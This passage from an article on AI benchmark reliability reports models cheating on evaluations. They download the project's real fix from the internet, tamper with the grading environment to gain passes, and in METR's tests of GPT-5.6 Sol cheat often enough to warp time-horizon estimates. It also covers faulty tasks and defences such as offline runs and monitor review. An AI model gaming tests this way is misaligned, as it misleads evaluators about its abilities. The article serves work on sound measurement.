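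How often this happens varies widely. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the project it was repairing in 25. CAISI searched its older logs and found only two such successes in 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks for OpenAI's o3 and none for four other models, though it warns that its search may have missed cases. According to The Decoder, AISI's cybersecurity tests of 2026 models measured cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributed the differences largely to how developers train their models. Readers therefore can't correct published scores by a standard amount.

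A weak grader also makes a model look better than it is. In the original SWE-Bench Pro setup, the tests ran in the same environment the agent had just used, so the agent's changes to that environment could affect the grade. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained passes this way in three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling did too. All of those passes became failures when Dan and colleagues graded the same repairs in a clean environment.

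The original grader in the ComtradeBench benchmark checked the form of a submission but never compared its data with the correct records. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. On the public leaderboard, a simple script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5. Replacing only the grader left all the models tied, because the scaffold was still completing most of the task for them.

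### One model, three time horizons

NIST treats any solution that goes against the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the model broke no stated rule, because the score no longer measures what it was meant to measure. Evaluators who discover cheating still have to decide what score to give the run.

METR (2026) faced this question in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. It detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. The same runs gave three very different time horizons:

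| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Its usual rule probably gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

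The figures are so far apart partly because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the success rate against the logarithm of task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5. If a model solves half of the 8-hour tasks, its horizon is 8 hours. If counting cheating runs as successes raises that rate to 73%, the log-odds rise by 1, and the curve crosses 50% two doublings later, at 32 hours. At 88%, it crosses at 128 hours. METR also has few long tasks to fit the curve to. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR considers every estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

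METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result. The test setup may have caused some of the cheating, since METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect the cheating rate.

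### Tasks that reject correct work

Faulty tasks often make a model look worse than it is. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and removed another 89, so 480 tasks (66%) were faulty. The table groups them by main problem.

| Problem | Likely effect | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading software or environment | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 |
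| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the task | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | The task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Other | – | 15 | 6 |

The problem could make correct work fail in 403 of these tasks, and it made the task too easy in 56. The figure of 403 overstates how many grades were actually wrong. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, often to stop the grader from running unrelated tests, and many correct solutions would have passed before that change.

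Unclear instructions had a more obvious effect. One task asked for a list of installed Mac applications, with names kept exactly as the system returned them. Agents therefore wrote "Sample.app", but the correct answer in the hidden test was "Sample", and no system had passed. After Dan and colleagues added the missing rule, all five systems they tried solved the task. They examined 27 such repairs, including 18 to tasks that every system had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

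OpenAI's audits found similar faults. For SWE-bench Verified, reviewers examined the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair or checked for features the issue report didn't mention. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the reviewers examined only tasks that were difficult for o3. But the roughly 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all of them were impossible to solve from the issue report alone, no model could score above 84% without guessing or already knowing the repairs.

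OpenAI therefore advised developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, based on 200 identified with AI agents and 249 identified by human reviewers. Dan and colleagues' figure of 66% is higher mainly because it counts every task they changed or removed, including those with minor grading repairs. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away its models' failures, but Dan and colleagues, who include one of SWE-Bench Pro's original developers, also found widespread faults.

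Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out. A model that copies some answers and loses other points to faulty tests may end up with a plausible score, so a plausible score is no evidence that the test setup works.

### Cleaner tests

**Network access.** The protocol for SWE-Bench Pro V2 lets the agent reach only the model's own server while it works, and removes the project's later history, which contains the real fix, from the agent's copy of the files. Some legitimate work needs the internet, though. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the most common use was installing software packages. CAISI now runs its programming tests offline, but allows package installation and some approved sites in cybersecurity tests. A complete block there could understate what a model can do in practice.

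The scaffold saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there. Anything the agent altered outside the patch no longer counts. This wouldn't catch a fake component inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches.

Reading the full transcript of a run can reveal how a model got its answer, but there are too many transcripts for people to read. CAISI has several models flag suspicious runs, and people check the results. The reviewing models did better when they were given the intended solution and the exact rules. Those rules also need to be clear to the model being tested. In one test, CAISI had told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, though it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. A model that obeyed such a rule strictly would have been at a disadvantage against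 one that ignored it.

Repairing a benchmark's tasks changes what its scores mean, so each release needs a version number, and developers need to report which version they used. Opus 5's 99.4% on the 642 tasks of V2 isn't comparable with an older score on the original 731. Dan and colleagues expect to find more faults as agents improve. Their review of failed runs by strong agents had already flagged 39 tasks that comparing instructions with tests had missed.

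None of these measures removes what a model memorised in training, and the repairs in SWE-Bench Pro V2 were public before the tested models existed. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks, which are expensive to make and harder for outsiders to check. ComtradeBench generates new data for every run, so memorising particular answers helps less, but a model could still have been trained on the same kind of task.
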